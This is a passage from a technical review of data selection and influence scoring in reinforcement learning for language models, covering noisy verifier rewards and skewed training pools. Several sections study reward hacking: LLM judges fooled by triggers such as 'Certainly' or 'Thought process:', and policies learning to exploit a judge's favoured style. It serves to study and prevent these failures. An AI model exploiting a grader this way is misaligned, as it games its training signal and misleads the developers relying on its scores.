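A much larger group consists of "reasoning shortcuts", which skip steps. These made up 23% to 30% of the correct answers with negative scores and 11% to 19% of those with positive scores. Many are not mistakes; one example calculates the area of a triangle with base 12 and height 9 as 12 × 9 / 2 = 54, which is all the problem requires. The score therefore seems to measure partly whether an answer is as detailed as the human solutions.

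By the same labels, 59% to 75% of the correct answers that I-PPO removed from the mathematics data had sound and complete reasoning. The filter increases the share of sound reasoning in the remaining data, but a negative score is weak evidence against any particular answer.

Shu and colleagues acknowledge that errors or poor solutions in I-PPO's validation set make its scores less accurate. They did not measure by how much, because their experiments varied only the size of the set. Accuracy fell somewhat with less validation data but was nearly stable at 75% of the full set. Quality is also harder to guarantee for I-PPO than for GradAlign, which needs correct final answers, because every line of a written solution contributes to I-PPO's target.

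### Effects that appear later

IIF and I-PPO measure local influence, which is a record's effect on the current round's update. Non-local influence also includes the record's effects on later updates and on the data the policy later collects. Liu and colleagues developed RL-IF to estimate this total effect.

RL-IF asks how the final policy would differ if one record had been missing from one update. Removing the record shifts the parameters by a small amount Δ, and RL-IF follows this shift through all later updates. Let ℓ be the loss that training minimizes, H the average matrix of its second derivatives, η the learning rate and P(x) the probability that the policy collects record x. With Δ₀ as the shift at the start of a round, each update in that round changes Δ to

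$$\Delta' = (I-\eta H)\,\Delta \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla \ell(x)\,\big(\nabla\log P(x)\cdot\Delta_0\big)\right]$$

The first term is the optimization effect. Later updates start from slightly different parameters, so their gradients also differ, which can shrink or enlarge the original shift. The second term is the sampling effect. The factor ∇log P(x) · Δ₀ is the relative change in how often the policy collects record x, and the rest of the term is the effect of that change on the update. This term is zero in the round that contains the missing record because the policy has already collected that round's data.

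The optimization effect alone can reverse a record's influence. Suppose a record moves two parameters by (1, 1) and performance improves fastest in the direction (2, −1). The inner product is +1, so the record looks helpful. If the loss has a second derivative of 2 along the first parameter and is flat along the second, each later update with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the first part of the shift by 0.8. After ten updates, the shift is (0.11, 1), and its inner product with (2, −1) is −0.79 because most of the useful part has gone while the harmful part remains.

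### What RINSE leaves out

RINSE, the filter that Liu and colleagues built on RL-IF, uses only the optimization effect. It works in windows of up to five rounds:

1. Ordinary PPO runs through the window, and RINSE stores all the data. The window ends early if performance falls.
2. The last policy in the window and its own rollouts provide the target gradient.
3. RINSE goes backwards through the stored updates and calculates every record's score in a single pass.
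4. It removes some of the records with negative scores, typically the worst 10%.
5. It returns to the policy from the start of the window and repeats the training on the remaining stored data.

Leaving out the sampling effect is partly justified here because the policy trains on stored data in the last step, so removing a record doesn't change what the policy collects within the window. Removing it still changes the data in the next window, which RINSE doesn't account for.

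Liu and colleagues also prove that the sampling effect stays limited relative to the optimization effect, under assumptions that include a falling learning rate. Including the sampling effect made almost no difference in the robot tests described earlier, but it mattered in FrozenLake. When they removed single records and retrained, the full estimate had a correlation of 0.69 with the true effects, compared with 0.46 for the optimization effect alone and 0.54 for a local score. The last two correlations have standard errors of about 0.16, which are too large to tell them apart. FrozenLake used a learning rate 50 times as high as the robot tasks, and its loss had much less curvature, which makes the sampling effect relatively larger. They did not measure the sampling effect in a language model.

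Across six control tasks, RINSE needed about 43% less data on average than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. The scoring and second round of training added 62% to 128% to the time per round, so RINSE saved less time than data. It took 10% to 36% less time than PPO on four tasks, but 3% more on a four-legged robot and 16% more in FrozenLake.

On a toxicity task similar to that of Hu and colleagues, again with GPT-Neo, RINSE trained more than three times as fast as PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. The comparison probably understates IIF's performance, because Liu and colleagues had both methods remove 10% of the data, whereas IIF removed about half in its original toxicity experiment.

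### Whether every negative score should count

The first-order argument implies that removing every answer with a negative score should improve the update. I-PPO follows this rule, and Shu and colleagues did not test removing only some of these answers. The control experiments suggest that the rule often removes too many answers.

On LunarLander, Hu and colleagues found that removing the worst 12.5% of the negatively scored records reduced the rounds needed by 28% on average, while removing all of them reduced the rounds by only 9%. In MiniGrid, a navigation task, removing all of them gave the largest average reduction (75%), but removing 12.5% was better for reaching PPO's peak performance. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a simulated running robot, removing half or all of the negatively scored records gave worse final results than no filtering, but every share they tried helped on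 the four-legged robot. Each score estimates the effect of removing one record while the others stay, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the effects of removing several records don't simply add up.

GRPO complicates this because each answer's advantage depends on the whole group. In the earlier example with one correct answer in four, the advantages were +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If a filter removes one wrong answer, the remaining advantages sum to +0.58 instead of zero. Recalculating them for the remaining three answers gives +1.41 for the correct answer and −0.71 for each wrong one, which brings the sum back to zero but changes the weight of every answer. If the filter instead removes the correct answer because of its reasoning, the three wrong ones keep their −0.58, and the update pushes the policy away from them without pushing it towards a better answer.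 Recalculating would set all three advantages to zero, so the problem would have no effect on the update.

Shu and colleagues chose PPO partly for this reason, since its advantages come from a separate network. Many PPO implementations still rescale advantages across the whole batch, which creates a weaker version of the same dependence. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) filters single answers within GRPO, using the gradients of the current batch as the target. It calculates the advantages before filtering and leaves them unchanged, so the remaining advantages generally no longer sum to zero. The proof that GRPO's expected gradient points towards a higher pass rate no longer applies, because the proof averages over all the answers the policy generates. The direction of the update therefore depends more on the target being right.

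*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* avoids the imbalance by keeping every answer and changing the rewards. A correct answer gets a bonus if its cosine with the target is above the average for the correct answers to that problem. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the new rewards, so they still sum to zero. Suppose two of four answers are correct, with cosines of 0.5 and 0.1, and the bonus equals the distance above their average of 0.3. The rewards become 1.2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.17, +0.81, −0.99 and −0.99. The less aligned correct answer still has a positive advantage, but a smaller one than the other correct answer.

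Filtering could also reduce exploration, especially if the target is the batch's average gradient. Suppose five answers use a familiar method and have gradients of (1, 0), while a sixth finds the correct result in a new way and has a gradient of (−0.3, 1). The average is about (0.78, 0.17), and its inner product with the sixth gradient is −0.07, so the filter removes the new method because it is rare. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary GRPO already has a milder form of this problem, because similar answers have similar gradients and give common reasoning patterns too much weight. It recommends removing near-duplicates and keeping varied answers, which is nearly the opposite of keeping the answers that agree with the average.

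None of the three main papers measured whether filtering reduces the variety of solution methods, but two contain related evidence. The share of problems with at least one correct answer was higher under I-PPO than under PPO in 24 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes only slightly. It should have fallen if I-PPO had narrowed the policy's range too much. Liu and colleagues compared texts from policies trained with and without RINSE at the same level of toxicity, and found that 79% of two-word sequences were distinct with RINSE and 72% without it. But this measures variety of wording in 30-token continuations, and a policy could vary its wording while always solving a problem the same way.

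## When the rewards are unreliable

Whether gradient-based selection can cope with wrong rewards depends on how the errors change a problem's gradient. Errors unrelated to an answer's content shorten the gradient but, up to a point, don't change its expected direction, whereas errors that depend on the content do.

### Errors unrelated to content

Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, whatever else the answers contain. Let r* be the reward a perfect grader would give and r̃ the reward the policy actually receives. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that

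$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the expected gradient, so the a at the front drops out. If s is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability and p the true pass rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\, s] = (1-a-b)\,\nabla p$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and correct ones earn 0.8. The difference is 0.7, so the expected gradient has the same direction as with accurate rewards but 70% of the length. When a + b = 1, as when a coin toss decides the reward (a = b = 0.5), correct and wrong answers earn the same on average and the expected gradient is zero. When a + b > 1, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones, and the expected gradient points towards a lower pass rate.

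Statisticians call the factor 1 − a − b Youden's index, or J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists error rates for two graders on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. A rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J = 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J = 0.50.

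Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, reward errors shrink the expected gradient most on problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. On these problems, the errors create most of the variation in rewards, which raises σ. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and large groups, the expected gradient keeps 70% of its error-free length at a true pass rate of 50%, but only 45% at 5% and 36% at 95%. Its direction still doesn't change, because the noisy rewards are also binary and the earlier proof applies to them.

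Selection still gets harder, because the errors shrink the signal but not the sampling noise. Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so a gradient shrunk to 70% of its length needs about twice as many rollouts to be as easy to distinguish from the noise. With the language model judge from the survey, the gradient would need four times as many.

The errors also make problems that the policy can't solve eligible for selection again. If all 16 rollouts on a problem are wrong, a grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers will accept at least one about 81% of the time. The problem's gradient is then meaningless rather than zero, and its score is as likely to be positive as negative.

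Cai and colleagues show how to correct for known error rates. Subtracting a from each reward and dividing by J gives a reward that is right on average, but GRPO cancels this correction when it centres and rescales the rewards. Their alternative needs only b and replaces the advantages with fixed weights, b for accepted answers and b − 1 for rejected ones. With the rates above, these are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones, so the update pushes the policy away from wrong answers and, in expectation, follows the true gradient. Such corrections help little when ranking problems, because the expected direction was already right.

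### Errors that depend on content

Real errors often follow a pattern. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought process:" can be enough for a language model judge to accept an answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors violate the assumptions of their formula.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a policy gives correct answers, ordinary wrong answers, and wrong answers in a style that the judge always accepts. It has one adjustable parameter for each kind of answer, and raising a parameter makes that kind more likely. The gradient for each parameter is the probability of that kind of answer times its reward minus the mean reward, with the subtraction done first.

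| Kind of answer | Probability | Gradient, perfect grader | Gradient, judge that favours the style | Gradient, random errors at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Wrong, favoured style | 0.20 | −0.06 | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The judge accepts 0.2/0.7 = 29% of wrong answers, so J is 0.71. Random errors at that rate would give the gradient in the last column, which is 0.71 times the true gradient. The judge's gradient differs from that column by −0.14 for plain wrong answers and +0.14 for wrong answers in the favoured style. This difference moves probability from the plain wrong answers to the favoured ones, and changing the learning rate does not remove it.

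The judge's gradient still has a cosine of 0.77 with the true one, because most of the early gain comes from making plain wrong answers rarer, which both graders reward. A selection method with a perfect target would therefore probably keep the problem. Once the probabilities reach 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, the cosine is only 0.12. A method that rescores its candidates against a reliable target can then drop the problem, while a method that selects only once will keep training on it.

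A wrong reference answer is another error that depends on content. In the earlier example, every incorrect rollout gave 15, the same as the wrong reference answer, so the gradient reversed exactly. Suppose instead that half of the rollouts give the correct answer, 12, a fifth give 15 and the rest give other numbers. The gradient then pushes the policy towards 15 and away from every other answer, right or wrong, and its cosine with the true gradient is −0.52.

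All of these cosines compare two gradients from the same problem, whereas a selection method compares a candidate's gradient with those of other problems. A preference for the number 15 on one problem probably has little effect on others, but a preference for a style can affect every problem the judge grades.

### GradAlign with coin-toss rewards

Yang and colleagues tested GradAlign on errors of the first type. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the *DAPO* problems and, for half of the problems, replaced each rollout's reward with a fair coin toss. The 2022 AMC was the validation set, and every method selected a quarter of the candidates. The paper lists 64 rollouts for estimating gradients. The table gives accuracy after 100 updates and the share of corrupted problems among the selected problems. The pass-rate method selects problems with pass rates closest to 50%.

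| Method | 2022 AMC (validation) | 2023 AMC | 2024–25 AIME | Test average | Corrupted at step 0 | Corrupted at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 49.1% | 68.2% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 17.8% | 29.9% |
| LearnAlign | 45.7% | 61.5% | 16.6% | 39.1% | 33.5% | 47.5% |
| Random | 47.5% | 58.5% | 15.8% | 37.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Pass rate | 18.1% | 28.5% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 81.8% | 87.1% |

The shares of corrupted problems also give an estimate of how far apart the scores of clean and corrupted problems are, assuming both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. At step 0, 17.8% of the selected quarter was corrupted. Each group makes up half of the candidates, so GradAlign kept 8.9% of the corrupted problems and 41.1% of the clean ones. The cut-off was therefore 1.35 standard deviations above the mean of the corrupted scores and 0.23 above the mean of the clean ones,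 which puts the means about 1.1 standard deviations apart. At step 100, GradAlign kept 15.0% of the corrupted problems and 35.1% of the clean ones, so the means were about 0.65 standard deviations apart.

By the same calculation, LearnAlign's separation fell from 0.53 to almost none (0.08). The pass-rate method separated the groups about as strongly as GradAlign but in the wrong direction, at −1.1 and −1.4. However, the calculation assumes equal spreads, which fits pass rates poorly.

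A distance of 1.1 standard deviations leaves a lot of overlap between clean and corrupted problems. Of the 1,280 problems GradAlign selects in a round, about 228 would be corrupted at step 0 and 383 at step 100. Even so, a batch of 128 problems contained about 105 clean ones at step 0 and 90 at step 100, compared with 64 under random selection.

### Why the separation shrinks

One likely reason is that as the policy improves, it solves some clean problems on every attempt, and those problems get a score of zero. The coin tosses that set the rewards for corrupted problems almost never produce 64 identical rewards, so these problems keep their meaningless gradients. About half of them score above zero and therefore rank ahead of every clean problem that the policy always solves.

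The experiment also went through its clean problems quickly. Its 100 updates used 128 problems each, for a total of 12,800 selections. If the corrupted share rose steadily from 18% to 30%, about 9,700 of those selections were clean problems. Only about 8,500 of the roughly 17,000 problems in the pool were clean, so GradAlign must have selected many clean problems more than once.

LearnAlign's results point to another reason. Its target is the average gradient of the pool, and the corrupted problems add only noise to that average. It can therefore recognise clean problems only if their gradients have something in common, and its separation of 0.08 suggests that they had little left in common by step 100. At first, a base model probably has things to learn that help with nearly every problem, such as finishing with a clearly marked answer. Later, what it still has to learn varies more from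 problem to problem.

The same change would make GradAlign's target noisier. Validation problems that the policy always solves stop contributing to it, and the harder ones that remain may have less in common with the candidates. Yang and colleagues do not separate these explanations. Recalculating the separation without candidates with identical rewards would show how much of the fall comes from problems the policy has mastered.

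### What the coin tosses leave untested

Fair coin tosses are the worst case for pass-rate selection. With 64 rollouts, about 95% of the corrupted problems have pass rates between 38% and 63%. If the coin had come up 1 only a tenth of the time, their pass rates would have been near 10%, and the same method would have avoided most of them. The collapse to 15.2% therefore demonstrates a weakness of pass rates but gives little indication of how often it matters.

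Coin-toss rewards are an easy case for gradient-based selection. Their expected gradient is zero whatever the coin's bias, so the scores of corrupted problems scatter around zero, and clean problems only need positive scores on average to be distinguishable. Yang and colleagues expect misjudged problems to usually have gradients nearly perpendicular to the target, but the experiment cannot test this because coin tosses guarantee it. A real judge's mistakes may produce gradients that are far from perpendicular.

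The experiment lacks a run that selects at random from only the clean half, which would show how much of GradAlign's 7.2-point lead over random selection comes from avoiding corrupted problems and how much from choosing well among clean ones. In another experiment, which used WebInstruct without added errors but the same model, validation set and tests, GradAlign's lead over random selection averaged about 2.7 points. The larger lead with corrupted problems in the pool suggests that most of it comes from avoiding them, although the two pools also differ in other ways.

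They also report no repeated runs with different random seeds. GradAlign's lead of 3.9 points over LearnAlign on the AIME amounts to between two and three of the 60 problems, so in a single run it could be due to chance. According to *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), evaluations of attribution methods in reinforcement learning generally lack results from repeated runs. The shares of corrupted problems are more reliable than the accuracies because each is calculated from more than a thousand selected problems. If a share of 17.8% comes from one round, its standard error is only about 1 point.

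Yang and colleagues did not test structured errors either, such as wrong reference answers or a judge with a preferred style. Problem-level selection may help more with some of these than with errors that affect single rollouts at random. If every problem has the same a and b, all expected gradients shrink by a similar amount, so the errors give no basis for choosing between problems. Errors concentrated in certain problems are easier to remove. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight rollouts of the same problem, although part of this may reflect the problem's difficulty.

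### One judge for both sets

GradAlign's main theoretical weakness appears when the same judge grades the validation problems and the candidates. If the judge accepts wrong answers for the same reason in both sets, its bias enters both gradients. Let ∇p_v and ∇p_x be the true gradients of a validation problem and a candidate, and let β_v and β_x be the parts added by the judge's bias. Leaving out the shrinking by J, the inner product is

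$$\langle \nabla p_v, \nabla p_x\rangle + \langle \nabla p_v, \beta_x\rangle + \langle \beta_v, \nabla p_x\rangle + \langle \beta_v, \beta_x\rangle$$

If the target is reliable, β_v is zero and the last two terms vanish. The last term is positive when the candidates and the target share a judge and both biases favour the same behaviour, and it then raises the scores of the candidates on which the policy can best exploit the judge.

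Suppose the first coordinate of a gradient represents better reasoning and the second represents a style the judge likes. A sound candidate has the gradient (1, 0) and an exploitable one has (0.3, 1). If the true target is (1, 0), their cosine similarities to the target are 1 and 0.29. If the judge's bias shifts the target to (1, 0.8), the similarities become 0.78 and 0.82, and the exploitable candidate ranks first. More rollouts would not correct this bias, because they would only estimate the wrong direction more precisely.

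GradAlign's experiments were open to this failure because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct provided all the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic openings raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate of accepting wrong answers to 66.8% on average. This does not show that GradAlign's policy exploited the judge, because the tests used answers designed to fool judges, while the policy would have had to discover such answers on its own.

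Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no amount of training data graded by the same judge is enough to guarantee that training makes accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer. The judge could make the same decisions whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong. The rewards, gradients and all scores calculated from them would be identical in both cases, so a method that uses only this information can't tell the two cases apart. The proof assumes that the judge never rejects a correct answer, and it doesn't cover methods with access to independently checked answers.

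Moya and colleagues also describe how accepted errors can reinforce themselves. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions that raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their model, where training follows the exact gradient, q grows whenever

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers also favours accepted errors over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because more frequent errors contribute more to the reward gradient. A shared-judge target would have the same flaw. It would combine s_G and s_H with weights 1 − q and q, so it would turn further towards the errors in each round in which exploitation increased.

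### Experiments on shared errors

No published experiment tests a shared judge in gradient-based problem selection. The sensitivity tests in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) are similar in design, since a validation set also guides training there, but they vary the set's difficulty and subject, not its grader. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how accepted errors spread between problems.

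In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. The model was small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer exactly. For each multiplication, the grader accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong one, so its error rate stayed the same. The researchers varied only how many multiplications shared the same accepted wrong answer.

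Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over the multiplications. Training reduced this share to 2.5% and brought true accuracy to 97.4% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one multiplication. When all 64 multiplications accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%. In a control model with separate parameters for each multiplication, the results barely depended on whether multiplications shared a wrong answer, so the effect came from sharing parameters.

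Training on one problem affects answers to others through the same agreement between gradients that selection methods measure. If a problem's grader accepts a wrong answer, training on that problem makes the answer more likely on the other problems too, and if the grader rejects it, training makes it less likely. As a rough rule, the other problems make a wrong answer more likely if the share of its probability that falls on problems whose graders accept it is larger than the policy's pass rate. This share also depends on how strongly the problems' gradients interact.

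Selection could tip this balance. Suppose the policy has a pass rate of 60% and the judge accepts a certain wrong answer on half of the problems in the pool. If the problems interact equally, training on the whole pool makes that answer less likely. If a biased target leads to a selection in which the judge accepts the answer on 70% of the problems, training makes it more likely, even though the judge's error rate has not changed. This example extends the rule to a case that Li, Pandey and Chen did not test.

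The results also vary more than the averages suggest. When all the multiplications shared one wrong answer, the final share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds, and the median of 11% was below the starting value. Whether errors increased or decreased overall often depended on the learning rate. But at every learning rate at which training converged, more widely shared errors ended up more common than less widely shared ones. In a separate test, two repairs to the grader that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, so a developer should first repair mistakes that the model makes on many problems.

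*SimHack* (2026) applies a similar idea to predicting exploitation before training. It estimates how the probability of exploitation on other problems changes when exploitation on one problem is rewarded, and identifies the problems from which exploitation is likely to spread. A developer could remove these problems from the pool before selecting data by alignment.

Other work guides training with a more reliable target. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) trains on all the problems but restricts each update to a few directions taken from a clean training run. Under ordinary training, the flawed reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, and true performance had fallen to zero by the second pass through the data. With a single trusted direction, the policy avoided this outcome for all 400 steps. With five or ten directions,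 it avoided it for 200 steps but learned the real task better, because it had more freedom to adapt. Moya and colleagues instead label some of the accepted answers as right or wrong and use these labels to correct the update. This reversed the trend in a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell.

The obvious safeguard for GradAlign is to use a better grader for the validation set alone. Only about 4% of the rollouts in a standard round of selection are on validation problems, so a much slower grader would still be practical. The candidates should keep the ordinary grader so that their scores still match the training updates. Checking the reference answers is not enough if the judge accepts rollouts that contain no answer. Using a different language model as judge may not be enough either, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such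 similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

### How much noise training tolerates

The value of filtering also depends on how much harm the errors would have done. Rad and colleagues treat training as a competition between good and bad answers and conclude that random errors affect only its speed as long as J is positive, because the bad answers still eventually disappear. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, the bad answers take over. Even rare rejections of correct answers can slow the last stage considerably, because the share of bad answers then falls in inverse proportion to training time rather than to its square.

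In their experiments, Qwen2.5-3B got better at writing Python programs when J was positive and worse when J was negative, as predicted. But the final accuracies in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that learning speed matters when training is short. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8% without errors.

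The survey's other results differ widely.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards flipped at a rate of 30%, Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapses |
| Rewards flipped for all of a question's rollouts, up to 15% | Best validation reward within 2 points of the run without errors |
| 10% of single rewards flipped | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
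| Wrong answers accepted if they contain the word "python" | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% without errors |
| Wrong answers accepted if they open with "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |

The last two rows come from small arithmetic tasks, where the grader's average error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. The rate depends on how often the policy produces the trigger, which can be rare at first and become common once the policy has learned that the trigger brings a reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) therefore argues that neither the overall error rate nor J can predict how training will go. The same holds for a coin-toss experiment, which has no trigger for the policy to find.

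*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* disputes some of the evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates noisy data. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on supposedly wrong reference answers, taken from the model's own mistakes, with little loss of accuracy. Rechecking these references with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a second language model showed that at least 16% were correct, because some problems had several valid answers or the original checker had failed to recognise equal expressions. When trained on truly wrong references, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean ones. Its score was about the same as that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

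Real annotation errors had a similar effect. The study checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Across five models, accuracy was 5 to 12% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Five modified training algorithms, including *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling and the correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only b, did no better than ordinary GRPO when half of the mathematical reference answers were wrong.

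Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to the kind of error. Random flips partly cancel out, while reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes consistently reward answers the model already tends to give. These incorrect references would test GradAlign better than random flips would. With a reliable target, GradAlign should give many of the affected problems low or negative scores, but none of the five algorithms in *Noisy Data is Destructive* uses gradients from trusted problems.

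### When random rewards seem to help

A 2025 finding appears to contradict the algebra. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse.

There are several competing explanations. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the policy and can strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the model had seen the test. According to the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and on a new benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The same paper notes that the model's measured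 starting accuracy was probably too low because the test format did not suit it.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees on both points. It reports gains in other model families and argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's. It also argues that clipping provides too weak a signal for the model to learn from and mainly makes its answers less varied, which helps when the model's most likely answers are already good. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that these accounts are incomplete. Two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, trained on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards, still produced different results. Because both checkpoints had the same rollouts rewarded, chance in assigning the rewards cannot explain the difference, so the state of the model must matter.

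An alignment score would not detect these effects, because with random rewards the score is sampling noise, and clipping is not involved in computing it. GradAlign's experiment suggests that little is lost by ignoring them, at least for Qwen3-8B-Base. Coin-toss problems made up more than 80% of the pass-rate method's training data, compared with 50% for random selection, and the pass-rate method ended 22 points lower.

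### Easier examples under noise

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues study pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. They call a pair easy if the two answers' rewards differ widely, and they assume access to a perfect reward model so that they can measure difficulty without other influences. Training on easier pairs gave better results than training on harder ones for reward models, for GRPO and for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. The advantage was largest for small models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of the pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

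Noise should favour easy pairs because it reverses large differences less often than small ones. Suppose the error in the estimated difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 1. It then reverses a true difference of 0.5 (a hard pair) about 31% of the time, but a difference of 2 (an easy pair) only about 2% of the time. If error rates are equal in both directions, J in the earlier formula is 0.38 for the hard pair and 0.95 for the easy one.

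This is compatible with the preference for pass rates near 50%, because the two kinds of difficulty are different. A problem with a 50% pass rate can still produce an easy pair, with one obviously correct rollout and one obviously wrong one. In mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1, any two rollouts with different rewards differ by 1, so a developer can't use the size of the difference to tell which rewards to trust. With a judge that gives finer scores, the developer could prefer problems on which good and bad answers score far apart. This would reduce random errors, but a judge that favors a certain style may produce the largest differences when one answer exploits that preference.

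## When the training problems are skewed

A candidate pool can be a poor match for the target task even when all its rewards are correct. Yang and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, useful problems are rare, as when a large pool of general mathematics problems contains only a few of the number puzzles the model should learn to solve. In the second, most problems are on the right subject but too easy to teach the model much.

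A pass-rate filter at least partly handles the second condition, because easy problems have high pass rates. It doesn't help with the first and can make it worse. If the policy succeeds on 5% of its attempts at the puzzles and about half of its attempts at many general problems, a filter that favors pass rates near 50% will select almost no puzzles.

### Finding a rare kind of problem

To test the first condition, Yang and colleagues mixed 4,000 Countdown puzzles with 20,000 problems from WebInstruct and 10,000 from *DAPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math for 50 updates, and each method kept the top 5% of its candidates. The validation and test sets contained only Countdown puzzles, which made up 11.8% of the training pool.

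| Method | Test accuracy | Puzzles among selected, step 0 | Puzzles among selected, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 34.0% | 92.9% | 62.1% |
| LearnAlign | 28.2% | 47.2% | 60.6% |
| Pass rate | 15.2% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| Random | 10.4% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

At step 0, puzzles were about eight times as common in GradAlign's selection as in the pool. The top 5% of 34,000 problems is 1,700, so a selection of that size would contain about 1,580 puzzles, or 39% of all the puzzles. The maximum possible was 42.5%, if every selected problem were a puzzle.

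The average scores of puzzles and other problems are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, measured the same way as the earlier gap between clean and corrupted problems. That gap was only 1.1 in the coin-toss experiment, even though the paper lists 64 rollouts for gradient estimation there and only 16 here. The two experiments used different models, but the comparison suggests that a problem's subject is easier to detect from gradients than meaningless rewards are.

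By step 50, the distance had fallen to 1.4, about the same as LearnAlign's. Yang and colleagues don't explain the fall. Perhaps the puzzles had one easily learned improvement in common at first, such as writing a valid expression, and their gradients became less alike once the policy had learned it. The policy had also seen many of the puzzles already. Fifty updates of 128 problems each use 6,400 problems, about 5,000 of them puzzles if the share of puzzles fell steadily. The pool contained only 4,000 puzzles, so some must have appeared more than once.

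The share of puzzles doesn't fully explain the test scores. The pass-rate method selected fewer puzzles than random selection, yet its test accuracy was 4.8 points higher. If this difference is not due to chance, general mathematics problems of medium difficulty helped the model with the puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on puzzles, although it made coding worse. The non-puzzle problems in GradAlign's later selections may therefore have been useful.

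Each problem's source was known in this experiment, so a developer could have found the puzzles without gradients. Keeping only the problems labelled Countdown would have made the share of puzzles 100% and required no rollouts. Yang and colleagues did not try this. The 4,000 puzzles were enough for such a run, since the 50 updates would have used each one 1.6 times on average. The run would have shown whether GradAlign gains anything by choosing among the puzzles or by adding other problems.

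Problems collected from the web often have no such labels, but their text may be enough to find the relevant ones. Zhu and colleagues compared text embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and found that CROPI's 100 top-ranked problems were closer to the validation set than randomly chosen problems were. When GPT-4o sorted the top-ranked problems for MATH by mathematical field, the mix was similar to that of the validation set. A search by meaning might therefore find many of the same problems with much less computation, but it would also find problems that are too easy, too hard or wrongly graded.

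### Why a pool average favours the majority

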